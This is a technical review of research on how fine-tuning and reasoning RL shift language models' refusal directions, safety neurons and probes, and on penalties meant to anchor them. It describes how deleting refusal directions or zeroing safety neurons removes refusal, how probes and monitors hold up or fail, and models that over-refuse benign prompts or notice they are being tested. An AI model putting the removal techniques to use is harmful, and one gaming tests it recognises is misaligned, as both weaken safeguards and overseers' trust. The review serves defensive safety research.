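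Du and colleagues suspect that the drift is one cause of the lost refusals, but the reverse is also plausible. At the last token of the prompt, the late layers compute the first word of the answer. An aligned model starts its answer with something like "I'm sorry" after a harmful prompt and "Sure" after a harmless one, and the measured direction partly reflects this contrast. If fine-tuning makes the model comply with both kinds of prompt, the contrast disappears and the direction changes, whatever made the model stop refusing. This would also explain why the drift is strong near the output.

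### A penalty on movement along the direction

To test their explanation, Du and colleagues added a penalty called ProCon to the training loss. For each layer and each token of a training answer, z = rᵀx is the component of the activation x along the refusal direction r. The loss becomes

L = L_task + α · Σ |z − z₀|

where z₀ is the value of z in the aligned model and the sum runs over all layers and answer tokens. The direction r also comes from the aligned model and never changes, so the penalty is a test of a frozen estimate in activation space.

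The researchers tried a light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training. They also tried a strong one (α of 1 or 2) during a warm-up stage, followed by ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then accuracy on reasoning problems:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
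| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong warm-up and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The light penalty barely reduced accuracy. Keeping the strong penalty throughout made the models even safer, but they improved less on the reasoning problems, so Du and colleagues used it only during the warm-up. The results were similar when they trained Llama 2 on grade-school mathematics alone. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to 51.4%, compared with 9.5% for the strong warm-up with safety examples. Accuracy was nearly the same (32.2% and 32.0%).

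The temporary penalty worked surprisingly well. After the warm-up, the models went through the same ten epochs of fine-tuning as before, with nothing holding their activations in place. Keeping a very light penalty during those epochs made little consistent difference. Most of the damage seems to happen early in training, when the loss is high and the updates are large. If the same were true of reasoning RL, a frozen estimate would only need to be accurate for a short time. But RL may have no such early burst, since Zhu and colleagues found that their model diverged steadily from its starting point.

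The experiments do not show that protecting this particular direction preserved refusal. The penalty keeps each activation's component along r fixed, but the direction still turns if training makes harmful and harmless prompts differ at right angles to r. Suppose their mean activations start 10 units apart along r, and training adds a difference of 10 units at right angles. The cosine between the old and new directions falls to 0.71, but the penalty is still zero. Du and colleagues nevertheless measured less drift with the penalty in all three models, perhaps because it restrained training more generally. They did not compare it with an equally strong penalty along a random direction.

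The safety examples also complicate the comparison. On their own, they reduced attack success against Llama 2 to 35.3%, so the penalty clearly had an additional effect on that model. Du and colleagues do not report the effect of the examples alone on Llama 3, where adding them to the strong warm-up reduced attack success from 37.9% to 9.2%.

Using this penalty would take more computation in reasoning RL than in supervised training, where the answers are fixed and a developer can compute every z₀ once. In RL the model keeps writing new answers, and the aligned model would have to process each one to supply z₀, much as it does for a KL penalty. The sum over tokens would also penalise a 10,000-token reasoning trace about 100 times as heavily as a 100-token answer, unless the developer divided by length.

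### OLMo 2 from stage to stage

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compares five released checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the pretrained model, the model after supervised tuning, the model after DPO, an RLVR checkpoint and the final Instruct model. Labunets used 60 harmful prompts from the standard AdvBench test set to estimate the refusal direction in all 16 layers of each checkpoint, then compared it with the final model's. From supervised tuning onward, the directions were "highly aligned" with the final one across layers. The paper reports the cosine similarities only in a plot.

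The pretrained model rarely refused, and deleting its estimated refusal direction made almost no difference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, in other models, the pretrained model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions found after post-training and steered the later models poorly. However, Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding pretrained model. These results can both hold if pretraining supplies a representation of harm that safety training later connects to refusal, and the pretrained model's difference in means also reflects many things unrelated to refusal. A frozen estimate of the refusal direction therefore has to come from a model that has already learned to refuse.

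The refusal direction barely moved after supervised tuning, but refusal came to depend on it more heavily. All four post-trained checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. When Labunets deleted each checkpoint's own direction, refusal fell much less in the supervised model than in the later ones.

### Possible reasons for the different results

The direction may stay stable during RL because RL changes the model less than supervised training does. The weight measurements make this plausible, but the OLMo 2 comparison supports it only weakly, because the direction was also stable from supervised tuning to DPO, which came before any RL and learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

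Another possibility is that safety data kept the direction stable. Du and colleagues' main runs had no added safety examples, whereas OLMo 2's later stages may have continued to train refusal. This explanation would fit both the growing effect of deleting the direction and Du and colleagues' finding that the penalty reduced drift further when they added safety examples.

The amount of training could matter too. Du and colleagues trained on the same data ten times at a learning rate of 0.0002, 200 times the rate in Zhu and colleagues' RL runs, although rates for LoRA and full training are not directly comparable. OLMo 2's RL may have been too brief to produce the drift that thousands of steps would cause. The models also differ in size, and a model with 1 billion parameters may represent refusal more simply than one with 8 billion.

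Neither experiment isolates any of these causes. Labunets points out that the OLMo 2 checkpoints differ in their objectives, data and number of updates, while Du and colleagues used only supervised training. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one aligned model on the same mathematics questions, some with supervised solutions and some with RL, until they scored equally well. It would include versions with and without safety examples and estimate every direction from the same prompts.

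*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) comes closer to varying only the training method. Three pretrained models, with 8 or 9 billion weights, were taught to refuse harmful requests by imitating refusals, by imitating reasoning that leads to a safety decision, or by preference tuning. The three methods used similar but not identical data. In all three models, the directions from imitating refusals and from preference tuning were closer to each other than either was to the direction from imitating reasoning. In the late layers of Gemma 2, the cosine between the refusal-imitation and preference-tuning directions fell gradually from 0.8 to 0.72.

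This suggests that learning to reason before refusing changes the direction more than the choice between imitation and preference training does. But Nguyen and colleagues measured where the refusal direction forms, not whether an existing one drifts. Their reasoning examples were about safety, not mathematics, and they deliberately excluded methods that generate new data during training, such as GRPO.

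### How much the estimate varies without training

A refusal direction is an average over a particular set of prompts, so another set gives a somewhat different direction even if the model has not changed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures this variation in Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The researchers built a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered normally. They then computed directions from 100 samples, each containing 32 prompts of each kind. These directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90.

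When the reference direction was also estimated from a random sample of 32 and 32 prompts, the average cosine dropped to 0.90. Independent errors in the two estimates would produce roughly this value, since 0.96 × 0.96 is about 0.92. A cosine of 0.90 between a direction estimated from 64 prompts before training and one estimated from 64 new prompts afterwards is therefore not evidence of drift.

Changing the source of the prompts matters much more. The average cosine with a reference direction from XSTest, a test set that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, was only 0.70. That is a difference of 46 degrees without any training, so cosines from papers that use different prompts are weak evidence of which model's direction moved more.

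Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes most of this noise. An unchanged model then gives a cosine of exactly 1, so a fall to 0.95 can reflect real movement. The shared sampling error makes large movements look slightly smaller. If the true directions had become perpendicular, an error of the size measured in Gemma 2 would raise the cosine from 0 to only about 0.08.

Even a precise estimate of a direction may be specific to the prompts used to produce it. Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts used to estimate it, and cautions that the results don't show whether the directions would work on new prompts.

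### What a frozen direction can still do after a rotation

How much a given rotation matters depends on what the direction is for. Suppose refusal now depends on a direction r₁, and c is its cosine with the frozen estimate r₀. Reading the activations along r₀ still picks up a fraction c of the refusal signal. Deleting r₀ from the activations leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the signal along r₁:

| Cosine | Angle | Signal read along the old direction | Signal left after deleting the old direction |
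|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 16° | 96% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 90% | 19% |
| 0.82 | 35° | 82% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 70% | 51% |

A monitor can therefore keep working after a rotation that would leave an intervention far from complete. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports an example from four model families. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations along one direction) trained to detect harmful requests in the base model worked about as well on a distilled reasoning model and on a chat model, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

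The paper measures the probe's performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. When the two groups are far apart, AUC falls little even if the gap between them shrinks. If their average scores differ by four standard deviations, AUC is 0.998. A rotation of 35 degrees reduces the gap to about 3.3 standard deviations, assuming equal noise in every direction, and AUC is still 0.990. On an independent set of prompts, the probe wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

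A high cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after training does not guarantee that the direction still controls refusal. Training could make later layers respond less to the direction without rotating it. Detecting this requires a functional test that intervenes on the *original* direction in the model after training.

### Refusal directions from earlier rounds of training

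Some refusal directions stay active through further safety training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models over ten rounds to refuse in several independent ways. In each round, they found a direction on which refusal depended, removed it and all the earlier ones from the activations on harmful prompts, and trained the model to refuse without them.

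In the final Llama 3 8B model, the directions from the first five rounds were still active on harmful prompts. Their average cosine with the activations was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. These cosines are small because an activation also encodes everything else about the prompt. The directions from the last five rounds had cosines close to zero.

At least three of the ten directions could still cause refusal. Adding any one of them made the model comply with fewer than 10% of harmless requests. But the model could still refuse without them, since deleting all ten raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison run where each round removed only the newest direction, deleting all ten raised the rate to 97%. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the main model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which their search for linear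 directions could not capture.

Those ten directions persist and affect refusal, but a developer who anchored them would miss the mechanism that keeps the model refusing when they are removed. Their persistence may also be a product of the method. Each later round removed the old directions before computing the safety loss, so that loss could not reshape them. Reasoning RL on mathematics would not include this step, so it could reshape them.

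### Probes and features followed through RL

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) follows a safety probe through fairly long RL training, although the reward was for harmlessness rather than correct reasoning. After 400 updates of a Mistral model and 1,000 of a Llama model, the original probe still scored 0.85 and 0.86, respectively, on the trained models. Both models remained very resistant to harmful requests, but they answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts from XSTest because they had learned to moralise at length or repeat refusal phrases. A probe can therefore keep working while a model's behaviour changes a lot, though rewarding harmlessness also encourages the model to keep distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

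*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studies reasoning reinforcement learning, but it measures the detection of arithmetic reasoning errors rather than refusal. Across RLVR checkpoints, error-detection accuracy changed by no more than noise in 16 of the 17 layers tested, and it varied by at most 0.034 at six token positions. Over the same training, the model's first-try accuracy improved and the activations at the output token changed substantially. The paper infers that a probe from the base model should keep working on later checkpoints. Stable detection accuracy doesn't quite establish that, since a probe refitted at each checkpoint would follow the direction even if it had rotated.

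Broader measurements of activations during RL show gradual change, mostly near the output. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large fixed dictionary. The Jaccard overlap between the active features and those of the base model fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716 during training. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 83% of their features. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. The dictionary left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained even before training, so it could have missed changes in refusal.

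Other training can make old probes useless much sooner. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Realigning the probes restored their performance, which suggests that the model still contained the information but in different coordinates. The paper recommends regularly recalibrating probes used to monitor a model during training.

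Du and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, but in a reasoning model, computation hundreds of tokens later may determine whether it refuses. The direction at the end of the prompt could stay fixed through thousands of RL steps while the computation at the end of the reasoning changed, so a study of long reasoning RL would have to track both.

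## Whether reasoning and safety use the same neurons and directions

Training may disturb refusal by accident, or learning to reason may require changing parts of the model that refusal also uses. The second possibility is worse for a frozen anchor, because an anchor strong enough to keep refusal from eroding would also block learning. Experiments on neurons, activations and weights all show some overlap between reasoning and safety. The overlap looks partial, so protecting a few directions may interfere little with learning to reason, while protecting a large subspace probably interferes a lot. Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised training rather than RL.

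### Reasoning-induced misalignment

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for a loss of safety that accompanies stronger reasoning, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned eight chat models with LoRA on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 then rated the models' answers to 300 harmful requests (the HEx-PHI set) from 1 to 5. The misalignment rate, the share of answers rated 3 or higher, rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but by 11 to 14 points in the two Mistral models and by less than half a point in three others.

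The researchers tested whether reasoning was responsible by keeping the same word problems but replacing each question with one the model could answer by copying a phrase. After this training, the average change was close to zero. The two Mistral models rose by 7 and 13 points while the other six models fell, so much of the damage to the Mistral models probably came from fine-tuning of any kind. Still, the original questions did 3 to 11 points more damage than the copying questions in all eight models.

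The style of the solutions mattered even more. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite longer solutions to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, but still reach the right answer. Training on these raised the misalignment rate by about 15 points on average. Training on solutions rewritten to avoid shortcuts raised it by about 2 points on average, and lowered it in five of the eight models. So a model can sometimes learn mathematics without becoming less safe, even if the two abilities share neurons.

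### Switching off safety-critical neurons

A neuron here is one component of the activations in a model's feed-forward layers. To find the safety-critical neurons, Yan and colleagues paired each harmful request with a copy that stated a malicious purpose, such as a plan to launder money. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 22.9% of the original requests and 5% of the copies. For each pair, the researchers recorded every neuron's highest activation over the request and the model's response, then selected the neurons whose highest activation rose most from the original to the copy. They classified the neurons selected for every pair as safety-critical.

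This procedure doesn't isolate refusal well. Qwen3-4B already refused most of the original requests, so in most pairs its behaviour did not change. A neuron that detects words about crime could therefore qualify without helping to cause refusal.

The researchers tested the neurons by setting their activations to zero. This raised the misalignment rate by 13.26 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19 points. Mathematics accuracy fell by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons.

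The first result is good evidence that the set contains neurons that support refusal, since deleting random neurons did not make the models more harmful. The second is weaker evidence that the same neurons support mathematics, because the selection favours highly active neurons, and zeroing these disturbs the network more than zeroing less active ones. A better control would zero random neurons with similar activation levels.

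### An entanglement score

Yan and colleagues also measured what happens to these neurons during training. Their score, the reciprocal activation shift, combines δ_safe, the average fall in activation on harmful requests, with δ_math, the average rise on mathematics problems:

RAS = 2·δ_safe·δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math)

This score is a harmonic mean, so it is large only when both shifts are large. Shifts of 4 and 4 give a score of 4, while shifts of 8 and 0.5 give about 0.9. But δ_safe averages over falls and δ_math over rises, and these can occur in different neurons, so a high score does not show that any single neuron has switched from safety to mathematics.

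The researchers computed the score at eight checkpoints of mathematics training and correlated it with the change in the misalignment rate:

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Rise on mathematics alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 |

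The score has the highest average correlation, 0.65, but in two of the four models the rise on mathematics alone correlates better, without using any information about harmful requests. With eight checkpoints, a correlation needs to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate. The score looks useful for monitoring a run, but the correlations don't establish that competition for neurons causes the loss of safety.

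### Removing reasoning-specific weights

If reasoning suppresses refusal, removing the weights specific to reasoning should restore it. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 8B models in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, and pruned those that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning data but not in the top 30% on safety data. The pruned models gave fewer harmful answers, while randomly pruning 20% of the weights had almost no effect.

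This is compatible with Yan and colleagues' experiment, because some of a model's neurons can serve both abilities while others serve only reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that post-training masks safety mechanisms rather than removing them. However, a model that has lost its ability to reason may also be worse at producing harmful help. The 7B model may also have had few safety mechanisms to mask, because its starting point lacked the chat model's safety training.

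Their prompting experiment shows more clearly that the models could still refuse. In both models, adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 29% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 11 points.

### Whitened cosines between reasoning and safety

Two abilities can use the same neurons and still correspond to different directions in activation space. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for safety and reasoning directions in Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion weights. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who measured ProRL.) Their safety direction S is the mean difference between activations after a standard refusal and after a compliant answer to the same 520 harmful prompts. Their reasoning direction R is the mean difference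 between activations after correct and incorrect solutions.

They compared the directions with a whitened cosine. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, and two unrelated directions can look similar because both lean toward the same high-variance axis. Whitening rescales the space so that the variance is equal in every direction. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula is

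cos_w(R, S) = RᵀΣ⁻¹S / √(RᵀΣ⁻¹R · SᵀΣ⁻¹S)

For example, suppose the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with R = (0.90, 0.44) and S = (0.90, −0.44). Their ordinary cosine is 0.62, but their whitened cosine is −0.92, because whitening nearly removes the first axis's contribution.

The whitened cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. Its size averaged about 0.13 across only the layers the researchers first chose to protect. In the last three layers of the 7B model, the cosine was between −0.68 and −0.75.

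A whitened cosine does not establish Zhu, Zhao and colleagues' inference that improving reasoning pushes activations away from refusal. In the example, moving along R *increases* the ordinary component along S, even though the whitened cosine is strongly negative. The researchers measure and later penalise displacement in the ordinary coordinates.

The estimate of Σ also comes from only 600 prompts, so it can detect variance in at most 599 of the 7B model's 3,584 dimensions. A small constant replaces the variance in the remaining dimensions, which gives them the most weight in the whitened cosine. The cosine's consistent negative sign is interesting, but its size is hard to interpret.

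Direct measurements of how activations shift are also mixed. After fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning traces, the 7B model's activations on harmful prompts moved away from refusal in all five chosen layers. The 3B model's activations moved toward refusal in some layers and away from it in others, with an average shift of almost zero, even though its safety fell about as much as the 7B model's.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also report that safety fell more on prompts with larger shifts away from refusal. They define movement away from refusal as negative, so its correlation with the increase in harmfulness should be negative. But the reported correlations are positive (0.475 and 0.277), which fits their interpretation only if they reversed one of the signs.

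### When the misalignment does not appear

The safety loss occurred in only some of the models that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues trained. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B Qwen model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B Qwen model. The rate fell slightly in two runs with a 14B Qwen model, from 7.0% to 6.3% and 4.7%. It also fell in Gemma 3 4B (from 12.7% to 5.0%) and Ministral 3 3B (from 34.0% to 30.7%), although both became worse at competition mathematics. Training the 3B Qwen model on different mathematics data raised harmful answers to only 12.7%, but did not improve reasoning.

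A change in response style explains much of this pattern. The 3B and 7B models never wrote a marked thinking section before fine-tuning, but afterwards they did so for 46% and 60% of harmful requests. About 40% of those responses were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the responses without a thinking section. The 14B model almost never wrote a thinking section after fine-tuning, and it stayed safe.

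The training therefore seems to have weakened safety mostly by teaching the models to think before answering. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode has a similar effect, but doesn't change the weights.

### A penalty along a frozen safety direction

To prevent the loss, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + γ · average over chosen layers of [(h − h₀)·S]²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the original model's activation on the same input. S is computed once, before training, and never updated. The penalty Du and colleagues used against refusal-direction drift also relies on a frozen estimate, but this one squares the displacement and covers only layers where activations changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

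| Model and training | Harmful answers | GPQA (science) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.0% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.3% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B, before training | 13.3% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.3% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

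The penalty brought harmful answers back to about their original rate. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a penalty blocks learning, because ordinary fine-tuning hardly improved reasoning. A harder test would be to add the penalty to training that normally produces a large gain in reasoning, and measure how much of the gain remains.

The 3B model's recovery also looks worse because the evaluation counted repetitive reasoning loops as refusals. Of its 300 responses, 181 were such loops, and in 56 of these the model wrote some harmful content before the response was cut off. Only 89 responses were ordinary refusals. The penalised 7B model, by contrast, thought before 18% of its answers instead of 60%, but the answers it did think about were harmful just as often as before.

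The penalty's effect on safety depended heavily on which layers it covered. When the researchers first penalised layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, displacement there fell almost to zero, but it persisted in later layers and harmful answers fell only to 18.7%. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 reduced harmful answers to the 10.0% shown in the table. In the 7B model, adding four layers to the original five raised harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%.

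The penalty's strength, γ, had no clear effect. The 3B model gave harmful answers 7.7% of the time with γ at 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5 and 13.3% at 5. Repeated judging changed these rates by only about half a point, so the differences probably reflect variation between training runs. If so, one run per setting isn't enough to measure reliably how well the penalty works.

### Projection tests in weight space

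Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether a weight subspace can affect safety without also affecting useful ability. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted each model's pretrained weights from its aligned weights and took the leading singular vectors of each matrix's difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics examples or 4,000 harmful ones.

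In their first test, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the new update inside the candidate subspace. This preserved the effects of both harmful training and mathematics training better than a random subspace of the same size did. A subspace specific to safety would have preserved only the effect of harmful training. They conclude that these are directions in which any update has a large effect, not safety directions.

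The results may still allow for a weaker form of specificity. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the average harmfulness rating from 1.74 to 3.41. The leading half of the candidate directions preserved 52% of that rise, compared with 21% to 25% for random directions. The same half preserved 60% of the gain in mathematics accuracy, compared with 50% for random directions. The advantage over random directions was therefore larger for harm than for mathematics. Two of the three Qwen models show a similar pattern, though the accuracy gains are small and the published figures are rounded.

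The second test used training data with 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics. This time the researchers removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, as a hard anchor would. Harmfulness fell, but mathematics accuracy also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions.

They also compared the leading subspaces of different updates directly. They measured overlap as ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / k, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, k is the dimension of the smaller subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates would be expected to overlap most, since both change safety. The results also held for a model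 that had learned safety through DPO.

These problems are serious for anchors built from weight differences but less so for those built from Fisher importance. The leading singular vectors show where alignment training moved the weights furthest, which may not be where refusal is most sensitive to changes. The candidate subspaces were also large. Even the smallest, 1% of the available directions, contains about 40 output directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows, and each can combine with any input direction. Guo and colleagues estimated that safety has a rank of only about 8 in each module.

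### How small overlaps add up

A cosine of 0.13 between one reasoning direction and one safety direction may seem to contradict heavy overlap between subspaces, but the two are compatible. Suppose an anchor blocks k perpendicular safety directions, and each has a cosine of c with the direction in which reasoning training wants to move. The share of the movement's squared length that the anchor removes is k·c²:

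| Protected directions | Share removed at c = 0.13 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 85% |

Blocking one direction removes almost none of the intended movement, while blocking 50 removes most of it. Overlap between two subspaces adds up in the same way. If every pair of directions from two 50-dimensional subspaces has a cosine of 0.13, the subspaces have an overlap of 0.85. In a 2,048-dimensional space, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.02.

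Subspaces that overlap heavily can also contain separate directions. For example, two perpendicular directions can lie in the same ten-dimensional space, so the subspaces overlap completely while the cosine between the directions is zero. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find individual directions that control refusal in a particular model, but they deny that these directions form a stable subspace specific to safety.

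The calculation is only a consistency check, because nobody measured the other 49 cosines, and the 0.13 comes from whitened activations rather than weights. It also estimates how much an anchor would hinder learning along the path that unconstrained training would have taken, and a constrained model may find another path. RL reached nearly the same mathematics accuracy when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained only 74% of the weights. How much an anchor hinders learning therefore depends on how many directions it protects and on how many other ways the model can learn the task.

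### Safety components before and after training

None of the experiments described so far used reasoning RL. Yan and colleagues and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used supervised LoRA training on reasoning data, and Ponkshe and colleagues used supervised training on mathematics and harmful examples. Li and colleagues studied distilled models, which had no RL stage of their own, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out. RL might cause less conflict, since its updates are much smaller than those of supervised training. It might also reinforce shortcuts or careful checking, depending on which earns more reward. Yan and colleagues found that this difference in style strongly affects safety.

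A direct test would be to identify the safety-critical neurons in an aligned model, apply reasoning RL, then identify them again by the same method and compare the two sets. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) repeated safety training five times with different random seeds and found that the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. A much lower overlap after reasoning RL would therefore be hard to attribute to randomness in training.

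Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, come close to this test, but for a different behaviour. They identified neurons in OLMo 3's 32B Think model that are unusually active when the model writes in its reasoning that someone may be testing it. They did this separately after supervised tuning, DPO and RLVR. The model mentioned being tested about equally often after the first two stages, but substantially more often after RLVR. The number of associated neurons also grew, as did the difference in their activity between passages that mentioned testing and those that did not.

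Some of these neurons also support refusal. In another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, holding them at their ordinary activity made the model refuse less, even in responses that never mentioned a test. When the researchers preserved the neurons' output along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusal returned. If the same link holds in OLMo 3, RL may have added neurons that support refusal, and a frozen set would omit them. Refusal rates on benchmarks after RL would also partly reflect the model recognising a test. However, a growing number of these neurons does not show that the original ones became less important.

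Two results from distillation and supervised training also suggest that new components may join the old ones rather than replace them. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that distillation adds attention heads for reasoning to those already in the base model. (Attention heads move information between tokens.) Yan and colleagues identified heads in Qwen3-4B that help it refuse when thinking is off. After mathematics training, the share of prompts on which the most frequent of these heads showed their usual attention pattern fell by 0.8%. Yet an internal signal that separates refusal from compliance fell by 44% at a key token, so a stable set of components is not enough to preserve refusal.

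The set can also be incomplete from the start. *ACTR* (2026) identifies "safety think neurons", which strongly influence a model's response to a harmful request when a reasoning trace is present but not when thinking is off. Estimating the set from direct refusals, without reasoning, would miss these neurons and leave them unprotected.

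## A safety circuit fixed at the start and held through 5,000 steps

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) came closest to testing a frozen estimate over long RL. Before training, they identified a small set of internal features that support refusal, and during training they penalised any change in how active those features were. After 5,000 steps, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters still refused 95.8% of harmful requests, compared with 61.2% when trained without the penalty.

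This is the best evidence so far that a constraint built on a frozen estimate can keep working through long training, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimate stayed correct, because Liu and colleagues identified the features only once, at the start.

### Choosing the features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what they do. A transcoder approximates one of the model's feed-forward layers with a much wider layer. The units of this wider layer are called features, and only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found these features at least as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders.

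Liu and colleagues scored each feature by its effect on refusal. If f is the feature's activation on a harmful prompt x, then

score = f · ∂ log π(refusal | x) / ∂f

The score estimates how far the log-probability of refusing would fall if the feature were switched off. A feature with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 scores 0.6. Liu and colleagues traced these effects with a software library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. They used 1,429 prompts from three sets and kept only the features that mattered in every set. They call these features, 1.2% to 1.8% of the total, the safety circuit.

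To check that the circuit affects refusal, they changed its activations while a Llama model answered 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, which they had not used to select the circuit. Setting the activations to zero cut the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of random features moved the rate by at most about 8 points in either direction. That control is somewhat weak, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and zeroing an inactive feature has no effect.

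The circuit clearly supports refusal, but about half of the refusals remained without it. Some of those may depend on attention heads, which these transcoders do not imitate, or on features that fell just short of the threshold. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the tool also tracks "error nodes", the part of a layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. A penalty on features cannot keep that part from changing.

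The score also misses features that could weaken refusal later. A feature that promotes compliance but is inactive in the aligned model has f = 0, so it scores zero and stays out of the circuit. This omission could matter because Guo and colleagues found that a growing compliance signal outweighed the refusal signal after benign fine-tuning.

### The penalty

At each training step, Liu and colleagues run the current model on 64 reference prompts and compare each selected feature's activation f with its activation f₀ in the aligned model. In the simplest version they describe, the penalty is

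L_anchor = Σ (f − f₀)² / 2σ²

summed over the circuit and averaged over the prompts, where σ² is an assumed variance. Training then maximises the usual RL objective minus λ·L_anchor. The values of f₀ never change, so a developer can compute them once and does not need a second copy of the model during training.

The gradient formula in the paper's main text does not match this version. It contains the factor 1 + log(f/f₀), which equals 1 rather than 0 when the feature has not changed. If f is a plain activation, training with that formula would push every feature down to about 37% of its original activation and probably weaken refusal. The anchored models kept refusing, so the code presumably uses a different formula.

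The transcoders and the list of features stay fixed, but RL can change any of the model's weights by any amount, as long as the selected features respond to the reference prompts as they did before.

### Refusal without the penalty

The experiments used two kinds of "self-evolution", in which the model supplies part of its own training signal. EVOL-RL, from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), is a form of GRPO that works without an answer key. It treats the most common answer in a group as correct and gives extra credit for unusual reasoning. In Absolute Zero, the model writes coding problems and then solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the solutions. EVOL-RL has no such check for correctness, so it is closely related to reasoning RL but not an example of it.

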